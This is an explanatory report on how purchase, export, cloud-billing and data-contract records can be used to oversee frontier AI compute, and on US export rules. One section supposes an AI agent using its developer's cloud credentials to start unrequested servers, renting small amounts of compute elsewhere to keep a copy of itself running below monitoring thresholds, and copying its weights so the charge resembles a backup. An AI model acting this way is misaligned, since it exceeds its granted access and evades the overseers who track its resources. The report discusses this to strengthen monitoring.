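# Monitoring cloud and compute procurement records for oversight of frontier AI

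## Why purchases of computing power are watched

Organisations that train advanced artificial intelligence, usually called developers, need enormous amounts of computing power, and nearly all of them get it from someone else. A developer either buys specialised chips and installs them in its own building or, more often, rents time on a cloud company's chips. Both routes leave procurement records, which are any documents or logs created when someone orders, pays for, delivers or allocates chips, computing capacity, storage or data services. Examples include purchase orders, customs declarations, bank transfers and cloud usage logs. Governments, sellers and the developers themselves can check these records for signs that someone is acquiring what they need to train a very large model, and can sometimes intervene before the capacity is in place.

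How well this works depends on what the chips do, who sells them to whom, and how much of that trade leaves a trace.

### Chips, rates and totals

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the parallel arithmetic that AI systems require. The best known are the data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) from the American company NVIDIA. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU.

"Compute", the trade's word for what these chips provide, has two meanings that a reader of records needs to keep apart. It can mean capacity, which is a rate: how many operations a machine can do in a second, in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). Or it can mean work, which is a total: how many operations a whole job took, in FLOP. A simple product connects them:

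total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the peak rate that a job achieves in practice.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a legal text that used both measures of computing power. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a total, and on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, a rate. At 40 per cent utilization, a cluster exactly at the second threshold performs 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cluster a tenth of that size, well below the threshold, takes a little under ten months. An invoice for chips therefore shows the rate but not the total, whereas a cloud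 bill in chip-hours comes much closer to showing the total.

It also matters whether the chips are used for training, the long process in which a model learns from data, or inference, which means running the model once it has learned. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, classify the use of thousands of AI chips for several months as large-scale, which is roughly what training a leading model takes. Running one copy takes far less. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives figures of 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a leading model and a single cluster of a few GPUs to run it.

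Serving an AI model to the public takes many copies of it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who holds and uses the world's AI chips, puts about half of OpenAI's 2025 computing capacity in research and training and about half in inference. An order for fifty thousand accelerators could therefore be for training a new model or for serving more customers with an old one, and the order form may not show which.

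### From chip designer to developer

NVIDIA designs accelerators and hires other companies to make them. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists the main ones: Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC produce the silicon wafers; SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory; and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the finished products.

The first buyer of a chip is often not its user. *Segment Information*, a note to NVIDIA's accounts, separates direct customers, who include server makers, distributors, cloud companies and some AI developers, from indirect customers, who buy through them. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, two direct customers, which NVIDIA does not name, accounted for 22 and 14 per cent of revenue. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan brought in $42.3 billion that year, but the company estimates that 76 per cent of the data-centre part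 of that revenue came from end customers in the United States and Europe, so the first invoice would be a poor guide to where those chips went.

Server makers and distributors supply the machines to data centre operators. This part of the market is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

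The developer comes last in the supply chain and may own almost none of the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialised GPU cloud, and OpenAI reportedly does so mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google DeepMind's parent company owns its chips and decides the laboratory's share internally, where no outside seller sees the decision. This makes DeepMind's capacity harder for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for DeepMind in December 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an NVIDIA accelerator), compared with 0.55 to 0.70 million for SpaceXAI, whose parent runs its own data centres.

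A large purchase of computing power is weaker evidence of frontier training than it seems, because Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading developers, although their share is growing.

### Why chips, when AI also needs data and code

A model needs data, algorithms and skilled people as much as it needs chips, but Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are the input to watch, and they give two kinds of reasons.

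The first reason to watch purchases of computing power is that the most capable models depend so heavily on it. In data ending in 2023, the computation used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, training computation therefore grew sixteenfold while a dollar came to buy at most twice as much, so spending rose roughly eightfold. Growth that large has to show up in suppliers' orders.

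The second reason to watch purchases of computing power is that chips are practical to monitor. They are detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. They are excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and look up their speed. They also come from a concentrated supply chain, in which one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build.

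| Property | Chips | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Data and algorithms are poor targets for oversight, mainly because people can copy them. A leaked dataset or a published training method spreads at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The US government ran into this problem in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Copying a file also leaves no purchase record, so someone who relies on those records would not notice it.

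The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and work from 2026 suggests that the "high" rating for detectability is generous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but had identified buildings that house only 15 per cent. The search for buildings covered only the largest sites, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they do suggest that researchers can currently identify owners from paperwork much more successfully than they can locate chips from satellite pictures. Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

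When monitoring starts also matters. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold and dispersed, and notes that smuggled chips may have no formal records. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat keeping new chips from uncontrolled actors as a separate problem from finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the control of new ones does as violations require less hardware.

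The purchase needed to reach a given level of capability will probably get smaller. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing work required by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a training run needs 100,000 chips today, matching its result two years later, with the same chips and running time, would take about 11,000 chips under the low estimate and 28 under the high one. An order for 11,000 chips is still large enough for several companies to notice, while 28 chips fill only a few servers. With a range that wide, nobody can say with confidence how long purchases will remain a good guide to who can build a given model. Techniques for training across many small sites would make them less reliable still. The case for watching purchases is strongest for the developer at the frontier at the time, which has usually just bought more hardware than anyone needed before.

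### Where someone can still say no

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes computing power in general as an "intervention point" for checking what AI developers do. Procurement needs a narrower definition of the term, which is a moment when someone can still refuse, delay or question a purchase. A typical purchase has several such moments, and they differ in who makes the decision and how much the decision can undo.

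Buyers often order computing hardware long before they receive it. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large orders. In August 2026, NVIDIA announced on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* that Amazon's cloud arm would deploy two million additional GPUs by the second quarter of NVIDIA's fiscal 2029, in mid-2028. The delay gives a seller or regulator time to ask questions before the buyer receives the hardware. It also makes orders a poor measure of capacity, because hardware in a two-year commitment may not be running yet and some commitments change before delivery.

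Paying for computing power involves banks, lenders and the buyer's own finance department, any of which can delay the payment. Designers of oversight schemes have given this stage little attention. Of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations and two include financial intelligence.

Delivery is the last chance to stop hardware before it changes hands. After that, a government that changes its mind has to seize the machines or persuade the owner to switch them off. NVIDIA's sales to China show how many parties can have a say in whether chips are delivered. In February 2026 the US government licensed small shipments of the H200, another NVIDIA accelerator, to specific Chinese customers, provided the chips were first inspected in the United States. When NVIDIA filed its annual report, it had earned nothing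 under the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

Allocation is the step at which an operator assigns capacity to a particular customer or project. Oversight is easier here when capacity is rented rather than bought, because a cloud company can refuse a customer at the outset, decline to renew, or withdraw access partway through. The UN board's brief mentions a reporting scheme in which the provider would check, before opening up large-scale capacity, that the developer had notified the authorities. The brief also acknowledges that a developer can look for a data centre in another jurisdiction.

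An outright purchase of chips is complete before the chips are in use, so anyone who wants to question it must do so earlier. A rental can still be questioned while the chips are running, because the customer is billed for ongoing use and the provider can cut off access. Usage logs show how many chips ran and for how long, but finding out what they computed takes a different and more intrusive kind of inspection.

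### Who watches, and what each can find out

Governments can compel answers and combine records from many companies, but they tend to learn of a purchase late and from forms that someone else filled in. Sellers and compute providers (companies that rent out capacity) learn of it early and deal with the customer directly, but they make money when they approve it. Within the developer, the finance staff who approve spending and the security staff who control accounts know the most about their own organisation, though they are not independent of it.

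Those who monitor purchases of computing power want to know the same few facts, including how much is being bought and who is really buying it, which may not be the name on the contract. A single provider knows only how much its own customers buy from it. If a developer rents 4,000 accelerators from each of three cloud providers, none of them can see that the total is 12,000. A government with reports from all three could add up the total, provided it recognised that the three customers were the same developer.

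The remaining questions are whether the growth has an explanation and whether anyone authorised it. Outsiders can test an explanation against a company's revenue, users or announced plans. Authorisation is mostly an internal matter because it depends on who had the power to sign and whether that person did.

### Two ways for a resource base to grow

The resource base of an AI system is the computing capacity, storage, data and money it can draw on. Ordinarily, people at the developer buy what the system needs. They plan the purchase, sign for it and wait for it to arrive. At the frontier, a purchase runs to thousands of chips or far more.

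An AI system might also obtain computing power by its own actions. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, might hold the password to its developer's cloud account and start extra servers nobody asked for. The charge would appear on the developer's bill and look much like an employee's. If the agent opened an account elsewhere, it would look to the provider like another small customer. If it broke into somebody else's machines, there would be no purchase, and any trace would be in the victim's bills and logs. Sastry and colleagues raised a version of this concern in 2024, warning that future models might spread through networks like a computer worm.

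A few GPUs can be enough to run a copy of a leading model, and any large cloud provider rents out that much hardware without scrutiny. A monitoring threshold of thousands of chips would therefore catch a developer's expansion but miss an AI system renting just enough to keep a copy of itself running. The size of such a small purchase reveals very little, so it is more useful to check whether a person with the authority to approve it did so.

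## Which records each purchase leaves

The buyer's files show who approved a purchase, but its size, arrival date and destination are mostly in the files of sellers, carriers, banks, customs offices and warehouses. Each of these records only the part of the deal it handled, so an overseer has to combine their records. This is easiest for capacity rented from a single cloud company, fairly easy when a large buyer orders chips directly, and hard for data purchases.

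### One shipment of servers, document by document

Suppose a data centre company in Norway orders 100 servers, each with eight GPUs, from an American server maker that will fly them out of the United States. The first document is the purchase order, which the buyer issues and the seller keeps. It gives the model, quantity, price, delivery address and requested date. The name of the person who approved it normally stays in the buyer's purchasing system. Hardware takes a long time to arrive, so the purchase order gives early notice of a purchase but is weak evidence of how much computing capacity the buyer has.

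The seller's export papers come next. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists the documents an auditor would compare: the purchase order, the commercial invoice, the export licence (or the exception the seller relies on) and a statement from the buyer about who will use the chips and for what. The bank also records the payer's name, the amount and the date of the payment. The payer is worth checking against the invoice. In one smuggling case in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's review of recent prosecutions, the money allegedly came from companies in mainland China and Hong Kong rather than from the listed end users.

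Shortly before the flight, the exporter files a form called Electronic Export Information with the US government. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists 28 mandatory items in *Electronic Export Information data elements*. They include the exporter, the foreign recipient (the "ultimate consignee"), the destination country, the carrier, a ten-digit product code, a written description, and the quantity, weight and value of the goods. Their export-control classification is required only in some cases, according to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces customs rules.

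The filing's unit of quantity depends on the product code. If the code counts machines, an exporter shipping 100 servers that contain 800 GPUs enters 100, and the number of GPUs appears only if someone includes it in the description. The filing also has no mandatory field for serial numbers. It does have a field for vehicle identification numbers, so American officials can use it to trace an exported used car more easily than an exported server.

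The filing also comes late, possibly a year after the buyer placed the order. In LegalFix's 2019 copy of the rules, the deadline is 24 hours before loading for sea cargo and two hours before scheduled departure for air cargo. CustomsMobile's February 2026 copy has the same deadline for sea cargo. A filing made two hours before departure leaves very little time to question the order.

Once the government's system accepts the filing, it issues a transaction number. Under the Census Bureau's trade regulations, the carrier must not load the cargo without proof of filing or a valid exemption, and the citation for either goes on the first page of the air waybill or, for sea freight, the bill of lading. These carrier documents describe the contents and name the parties. The transaction number is probably the most useful link in the chain because it ties a government record to a commercial one. In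 February 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection proposed in *Electronic Export Manifest for Vessel Cargo* to collect manifests for sea cargo electronically and in advance as well.

When the servers reach Norway, the warehouse writes a receiving report with the date and quantity, which an auditor can match to the waybill. The data centre company then installs the machines and, if it is well organised, lists every serial number and the rack that holds it. This inventory is the best evidence in the chain that particular chips are in a particular building, but US rules mostly don't require it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, holds licence applications and export filings. Those records show the total a company has received over time, but not what is in its building now. The exception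 is a class of pre-approved foreign data centres, called Data Center Validated End Users, which must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

All of this assumes that the servers are exported from the United States. If an assembler in Taiwan ships the same machines straight to Norway, there is no US export filing, and an overseer has to look for the Taiwanese export declaration and the Norwegian import declaration. If a developer in Texas buys from a warehouse in California, no customs document covers the sale. There may be an import declaration from when the servers first entered the country, but it would name whoever imported them. Customs records are therefore sparsest for American developers building in the United States.

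### Where resellers break the chain

Many chips pass through more companies than this. Avellar and Grunewald describe a market in which a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell mostly to the many resellers around the world and rarely to the final customer.

Suppose the same 100 servers take that route. The server maker sells them to an American distributor, the distributor exports them to a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller sells 60 to one local company and 40 to another. The export filing doesn't name the maker, because the Census Bureau's regulations treat the distributor as the exporter after a domestic sale. The filing may not name the users either, because the eCFR text treats the reseller as the ultimate consignee if the distributor doesn't know who the end user is or the reseller is putting the servers into stock. The local sales cross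 no border, so the only records of the 60/40 split are the reseller's invoices and delivery notes, and whatever the two buyers kept.

Purchase order numbers don't help much in tracing a product from maker to user, because each buyer in the chain issues its own. The reseller's order to the distributor and the end customer's order to the reseller have nothing in common except, perhaps, a product name. Serial numbers stay the same through every resale, but they can only link the maker to the user if each company records them at each handover, and the export form doesn't require this.

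Stock-keeping also makes the recorded dates less useful. A server that sits in Singapore for five months has an export date and an arrival date, but neither shows when someone started using it.

In the filing, the exporter must classify the recipient as a direct consumer, a government entity, a reseller or other/unknown. An official with access to the filings could therefore find out how many accelerators went to resellers and ask those resellers for their sales records. Outside researchers could not do this, because the rule in the eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* makes export filings confidential.

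Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following every chip through such a network isn't feasible. They rate document checks as low in effectiveness, partly because people forge documents, and think the checks are most practical for confirming that American companies aren't selling directly to prohibited customers. That seems right for smuggling, but the documents are more useful for monitoring a frontier developer, because a company that needs tens of thousands of accelerators will find it hard to get them in small lots from resellers.

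### What a cloud company records

Renting computing capacity produces no bill of lading. It also produces no export filing, even when the customer and the machines are in different countries, because the Census Bureau's regulations cover physical goods and exclude electronic transmissions. The compute provider keeps the records, and the customer gets copies of many of them.

The *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (FOCUS, 2026), a common format for cloud bills, is a convenient guide to what those bills contain. It is meant for finance teams comparing charges from several providers, but many of its fields would be just as useful to an overseer.

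The earliest record is usually a long-term commitment, a customer's promise to use a certain quantity or spend a certain amount. FOCUS's *Contract Commitment* has 30 columns for such a deal, including its creation, start and end dates, quantity, unit, cost and current status. If a developer signs in January for capacity that starts in September, the record has both dates, and anyone entitled to see it has eight months' notice. How informative the record is depends on the unit. A promise to spend $500 million, unlike a promise to rent 5,000 GPU servers, could cover accelerators, storage or ordinary web hosting.

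A reservation leaves a more specific record. AWS, Amazon's cloud arm, lets customers book blocks of GPU servers up to eight weeks ahead, with a limit of 64 servers per block and 256 in total. According to AWS's technical blog, customers pay upfront and can book a block for up to six months, so the booking and the payment can both come weeks before the servers are used. AWS says a 64-server block has 512 GPUs, so the 256-server limit comes to 2,048 GPUs. That is well short of what a frontier training run needs, and a developer who wants more has to arrange it some other way.

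Allocation records then show who got the reserved machines. In the FOCUS format, *Capacity Reservation ID* ties a charge to a particular reservation, and *Capacity Reservation Status* distinguishes used capacity from unused. Unused capacity matters because a developer that has booked 2,000 GPUs and left them idle still controls them, but a count based on running jobs would be zero. The account that pays may also differ from the account that runs the jobs. AWS's *Column Definitions* lists separate fields for the two, and AWS lets an organisation share a reserved block among several accounts.

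Metered usage is recorded well before the invoice is issued. AWS delivers its usage report at least once a day and can break it down by hour and by individual resource. According to AWS's *Viewing your finalized report*, the invoice number stays blank until AWS has issued the month's bill, which the column definitions put at around the 6th or 7th of the following month. A cluster that starts on 1 June therefore appears in the usage report by about 2 June, but its charges aren't final until early July.

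### Reading a billing line

Nebius' *FOCUS fields* documents the AI cloud company's billing export. The fields in this table come from that document, except the GPU count, which comes from the FOCUS standard. The entries are invented and describe one server with eight GPUs over one day.

| Field | Invented entry | What an overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| BillingAccountName | Fjord Models | Which account pays |
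| x_ContainerName | project-7 | Which of the customer's projects ran up the charge |
| ResourceType | computeinstance | The charge is for a server, not a disk |
| RegionId | eu-north1 | Roughly where the server is |
| ChargePeriodStart and ChargePeriodEnd | 1 June, 2 June | When the customer had it |
| SkuPriceDetails | GpuCount: 8 | How many GPUs the server has |
| ConsumedQuantity and ConsumedUnit | 24 hours | How long it ran |
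| ListCost | $576.00 | The price before discounts |
| BilledCost | $403.20 | The amount that goes on the invoice |

Multiplying 8 GPUs by 24 hours gives 192 GPU-hours. A hundred such lines for the same day come to 19,200 GPU-hours, which is 800 GPUs running around the clock, as many as were in the Norwegian shipment. One file is enough to get that number here, whereas getting it from the customs papers took several companies' documents and some luck with the product description.

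FOCUS, the common format for cloud billing data, works only if the provider fills in the fields. It defines GpuCount within the *SKU Price Details* column but only recommends including it, and the whole column may be empty. Microsoft's preview version of the export lacks that column and the standard reservation fields, although Microsoft explains how to recover much of the information from its own columns. Alibaba Cloud's preview export includes a column for the quantity consumed but leaves it empty. An overseer who wanted to add up one developer's GPU-hours across several clouds would need a separate method for each.

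Providers also revise billing data after first releasing it. FOCUS lets a provider correct earlier data by overwriting it, by adding the difference, or by adding a full reversal and a new entry. Overwriting leaves no trace of the earlier version unless somebody saved a copy, and an investigator trying to establish what a company could have known on a given date would want the old files. FOCUS also has a field for the customer's purchase order number. An auditor can use it to trace a charge to an internal approval, or to notice that a large charge has none, though the field may be empty.

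Like an order for chips, a billing line for a rented server doesn't distinguish training from inference. But Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that every provider has at least billing information and basic technical data on how its hardware is used, and could probably develop ways to recognise large training runs from these without reading the customer's code. The billing export alone isn't enough to identify them.

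Smaller markets for computing power produce some less familiar records. SF Compute, where customers buy capacity for chosen periods, keeps records of orders, balances of owned computing time, and the permissions of each user and software token. Customers can also have software place buy and sell orders automatically to keep their capacity at a set level. On such a market, an order may have been placed by software without a person deciding on it, and the original buyer may have resold the capacity.

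### Storage and networking

Disks, switches and cables come with the same paperwork as servers and often arrive at about the same time, because servers are of little use without them. In the cloud, storage and networking appear as additional lines on the bill. For example, Nebius charges for storage space and network disks, and the FOCUS format has properties for disk capacity and maximum network speed.

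Purchases of networking equipment can indicate what a buyer plans to do with its chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections, whereas copies of a finished model can serve users from separate groups of machines. An order for accelerators and enough high-speed switches to connect them all is therefore better evidence of planned training than an order for accelerators alone. It is still far from proof, because an operator may want a cluster that can do either job.

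Storage is weaker evidence, mainly because AI text data takes up so little room. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read, takes up 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token. That fits on three 20-terabyte hard drives, so a developer's bill for storing text may be too small to notice. Video takes up far more room, but streaming companies and security firms store a lot of it too, so a huge storage bill may belong to a business with no interest in AI.

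The finished model is even smaller. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If an AI system copied such a model to a new account, the storage charge would look like the charge for an ordinary backup.

### Labelling, licensed data and training environments

Developers buy data in several forms. Labelling companies pay people to write or grade example answers. Publishers and archives sell licences to train on their material. Other suppliers build training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. Examples include a mock online shop and a set of programming problems with automatic tests.

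The paperwork resembles that of any professional service. A labelling contract comes with work orders that specify the subject, the number of items, the workers' expertise and the delivery dates. A licence sets out the material, the permitted uses, the term and the fee. A training environment comes with a contract, a technical specification, and either a software delivery or a login. The supplier and the developer each hold copies, and the bank has a record of the payments. A licence may be signed years before training begins, while labelled data and environments can keep arriving throughout the work.

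Data contracts, unlike chip orders, can reveal what a developer wants its model to be good at. A work order for 5,000 graded virology problems from people with doctorates in the subject is a fairly direct sign that someone wants a model to know virology. So a data contract might be a good reason to ask a developer about its plans, even if it costs very little compared with the hardware.

Data purchases, though, are a poor measure of a growing resource base. They have no common unit. One supplier may charge by the hour, another by the task and another a flat fee, and none of these converts into capability the way GPU-hours convert into computing work. A developer can also use one delivery in any number of training runs. If its own staff write the examples, or it takes material from the open web, there is no purchase to find. Data sent over the internet doesn't generate an export filing either.

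Developers can also have another model produce the training examples, in which case the purchase may look like ordinary use of an AI service. For Amazon's Bedrock, which runs ready-made models for customers, AWS (2026) replaced the generic label "Usage" in its cost reports with named operations such as "InvokeModelInference". The bill now shows that the customer asked a model for answers, but not whether the customer trained another model on them.

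Verification research has not focused on data purchases. All ten methods that Avellar and Grunewald assess concern chips or computing capacity. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider currently can't verify the type of training data in a workload without direct access to the customer's code and data. An overseer relying on a data contract would face a similar difficulty, because the contract shows what the developer bought but not whether any model was trained on it.

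### Capacity without an ordinary sale

Some of the largest holdings of computing power never involve a sale between independent companies. Records of them still exist, but in places that someone looking for chip sellers' invoices wouldn't think to check.

A company that designs its own accelerators, as Google does with the TPU, orders their manufacture instead of buying finished chips. The foundry has a record of the wafers ordered, the memory supplier has a record of the memory ordered, and the assembler has a count of finished boards. Wafer orders come earliest, but converting them into a number of chips requires the chip's size and the share of chips that work, which the foundry and the designer know but outsiders have to estimate. The assembler's count comes later but is simpler. If the company exports the boards from the United States to its own data centre abroad, it still has to file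 the export form, giving the cost of the goods instead of a selling price.

Transfers within a corporate group are harder to follow. When a parent company gives its AI laboratory another 50,000 accelerators, the evidence may be an internal allocation decision, an entry in the accounts or a changed setting in the software that assigns machines to teams. If the transfer involves an export from the United States, the filing must show whether either party owns 10 per cent or more of the other, which at least identifies the deal as internal. Domestic transfers have no such filing. Internal platforms can produce usage reports in the same format as a commercial cloud, and FOCUS provides for this, but the parent decides whether to keep the reports and can set the internal price at zero. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover internal provision explicitly, so that a developer can't avoid the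 rules by not counting itself as a customer.

Leasing leaves many records, but the same chips can be counted several times. Suppose investors set up a company solely to borrow money, buy 10,000 accelerators and lease them to a cloud operator, which rents them to a developer. The seller's invoice names the financing company. The lender has a loan agreement and probably a schedule of the equipment that secures it, possibly with serial numbers. The lease gives start and end dates, and the cloud operator has the usage records. If the owner, operator and developer each report 10,000 accelerators, an overseer who adds up the reports will count 30,000. Reports need to state whether a company owns, operates or uses the chips, much as the FOCUS format separates the company that hosts a service from the one that sends the invoice.

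A cloud company may also supply computing time in return for shares in a developer. Suppose it grants 10 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 1,140 GPUs for a year, with a list price of $30 million. The investment agreement records the exchange. The billing data would show $30 million in usage charges, $30 million in credits and nothing due, so a bank would have no payment to examine. The credits would not change the usage quantities, so overseers have good reason to ask cloud companies for hours as well as dollars.

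### The records compared

| Record | Who holds it | When it appears | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Buyer and seller | Often months or years before use | Someone ordered this quantity | Whether delivery will happen; who will use the chips |
| Invoice and bank transfer | Seller, buyer and bank | From deposit to after delivery | The amount due and who paid | Whether the payer is the user |
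| Export filing | Exporter and US government | Hours or days before departure | The declared goods, value and recipient | Serial numbers; users behind a reseller |
| Bill of lading or air waybill | Carrier, exporter and recipient | At shipment | A carrier took charge of the cargo | What is inside the boxes; later resale |
| Warehouse receipt | Receiving company | On arrival | This many items came in | Where they went next |
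| Serial-number inventory | Data centre operator | At installation, if at all | Which machines the operator lists at a site | Who rents them and for what |
| Cloud commitment | Provider and customer | Up to years before use | A promise to spend or use | The type of chip, if the promise is in dollars |
| Capacity reservation | Provider and customer | Up to eight weeks before use at AWS | Machines booked for set dates | Which account or project will run on them |
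| Usage report | Provider and customer | Within about a day of use at AWS | Hours of capacity used | Training or inference; use at other clouds |
| Cloud invoice | Provider and customer | After the month ends | The final amount due | Usage that credits paid for, if only the total is available |
| Storage and network records | Seller or provider, and customer | Around the time of installation or use | Space and connections acquired | Whether AI is the purpose |
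| Data contract | Supplier and developer | Years before training, or during it | The subject and the agreed delivery | Whether a model trained on it; in-house data |
| Manufacturing order | Foundry, other suppliers and chip designer | Months before use | Wafers or parts ordered | The number of working chips |
| Internal allocation | Parent company | At or before use | Which team received capacity | Whether the parent's figures are complete |
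| Lease and loan file | Financing company, lender and operator | Before or at delivery | Who owns and who operates the chips | Which developer uses them |
| Compute-for-equity agreement | Provider and developer | Before use | How much computing time the provider promised | When, or whether, the developer uses it |

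## Which laws give access to the records

Private companies hold most of these records, so a government can see them only if a law requires the companies to send them or lets officials request them. The existing laws each have a narrow purpose. American export law now extends to the customer records of data centres abroad, because the US government wants to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips. Under EU law, the European Commission is told how much computation went into a model. No federal law currently requires an American developer to report buying or renting accelerators within the United States, although an executive order did for about a year.

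### American plans for a general view, 2021 to 2025

The first attempt, Executive Order 13984, was a response to foreign hackers renting American servers under false names and had little to do with AI. President Trump signed it on 19 January 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to write rules that would make US cloud companies verify who their foreign customers were. The companies would have kept each customer's name, address, identity number, payment details, email address and telephone number, along with the IP addresses and times of its logins. These records would not have shown how much capacity a customer rented.

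President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, went much further. It required reports on large training runs, with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. It also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. This duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, and it applied to American buyers at home. No other US measure has come as close to requiring buyers to report large purchases. But it takes roughly 100,000 H100s to reach the cluster threshold, and the order counted only machines in a single data centre, so a developer with 60,000 at each of two sites had no hardware to report.

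Commerce then published two proposed rules. The January 2024 proposal would have put the 2021 order into effect and added a reporting requirement for AI. US cloud companies would have had to identify each foreign customer and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. If a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model useful for cyberattacks, the cloud company would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have included an estimate of the operations involved, the expected start and end dates, and the type of accelerator. These details would have helped show whether the customer was training a model, which a cloud bill doesn't establish. The proposal did not cover American customers.

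The September 2024 proposal would have required American developers to notify BIS every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. Since large hardware orders often take longer than six months to arrive, BIS would usually have learned of a cluster after the order but before the machines were running.

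Neither proposal became a final rule. When the 2023 order was revoked in January 2025, the reporting duties ended, as did the instruction behind the September proposal. The 2021 order survived, but it is only an instruction to write rules, so American cloud companies still have no general federal duty to verify their foreign customers.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, would have given BIS information on most large exports of advanced chips through licence applications. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement, with tiers of countries and limits on how many chips some of them could receive. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

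That rescission also makes it harder to count chips abroad. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, with its inventory logs and twice-yearly reports, among the parts BIS removed. BIS appears to have given up its only regular count of chips in foreign data centres, although the same document gave it much more information about who rents the chips.

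### What triggers the Remote Access Rule

That document is the Remote Access Rule. For several years, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American accelerators but apparently could rent them in other countries. According to a National Law Review article (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026 to close that route. It is an interim final rule, so BIS collects public comments after it takes effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date and 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

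The rule works mainly through hardware suppliers. A company needs a licence to send advanced accelerators, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is BIS's measure of a chip's speed, calculated as its peak operations per second weighted by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. Restricted companies are those that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

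By National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s are enough to meet the new threshold. In the earlier example, 100 servers with 800 GPUs went to Norway. If those GPUs are H100s, the shipment needs a licence when the Norwegian company plans to rent all of them to a Chinese developer, but it doesn't meet the new threshold when the company plans to rent 700 to the developer and 100 to a local bank.

An older provision, section 744.23 of the export regulations (2023), might still apply. BIS now reads it as covering any data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing capacity. The Chinese developer would be well over half, with 700 of the building's 800 GPUs. If the Norwegian company had 5,000 GPUs and rented out the same 700, neither test would cover the rental.

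An operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer over several of its own sites, because BIS adds up capacity across linked data centres. These are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, even if the link is only digital. The rule seems weaker against a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators. Each operator is below the limit and may not know about the other four. If the customer joins the five sites for one job, BIS could argue that they are linked, but it would first have to learn that the customer had joined them.

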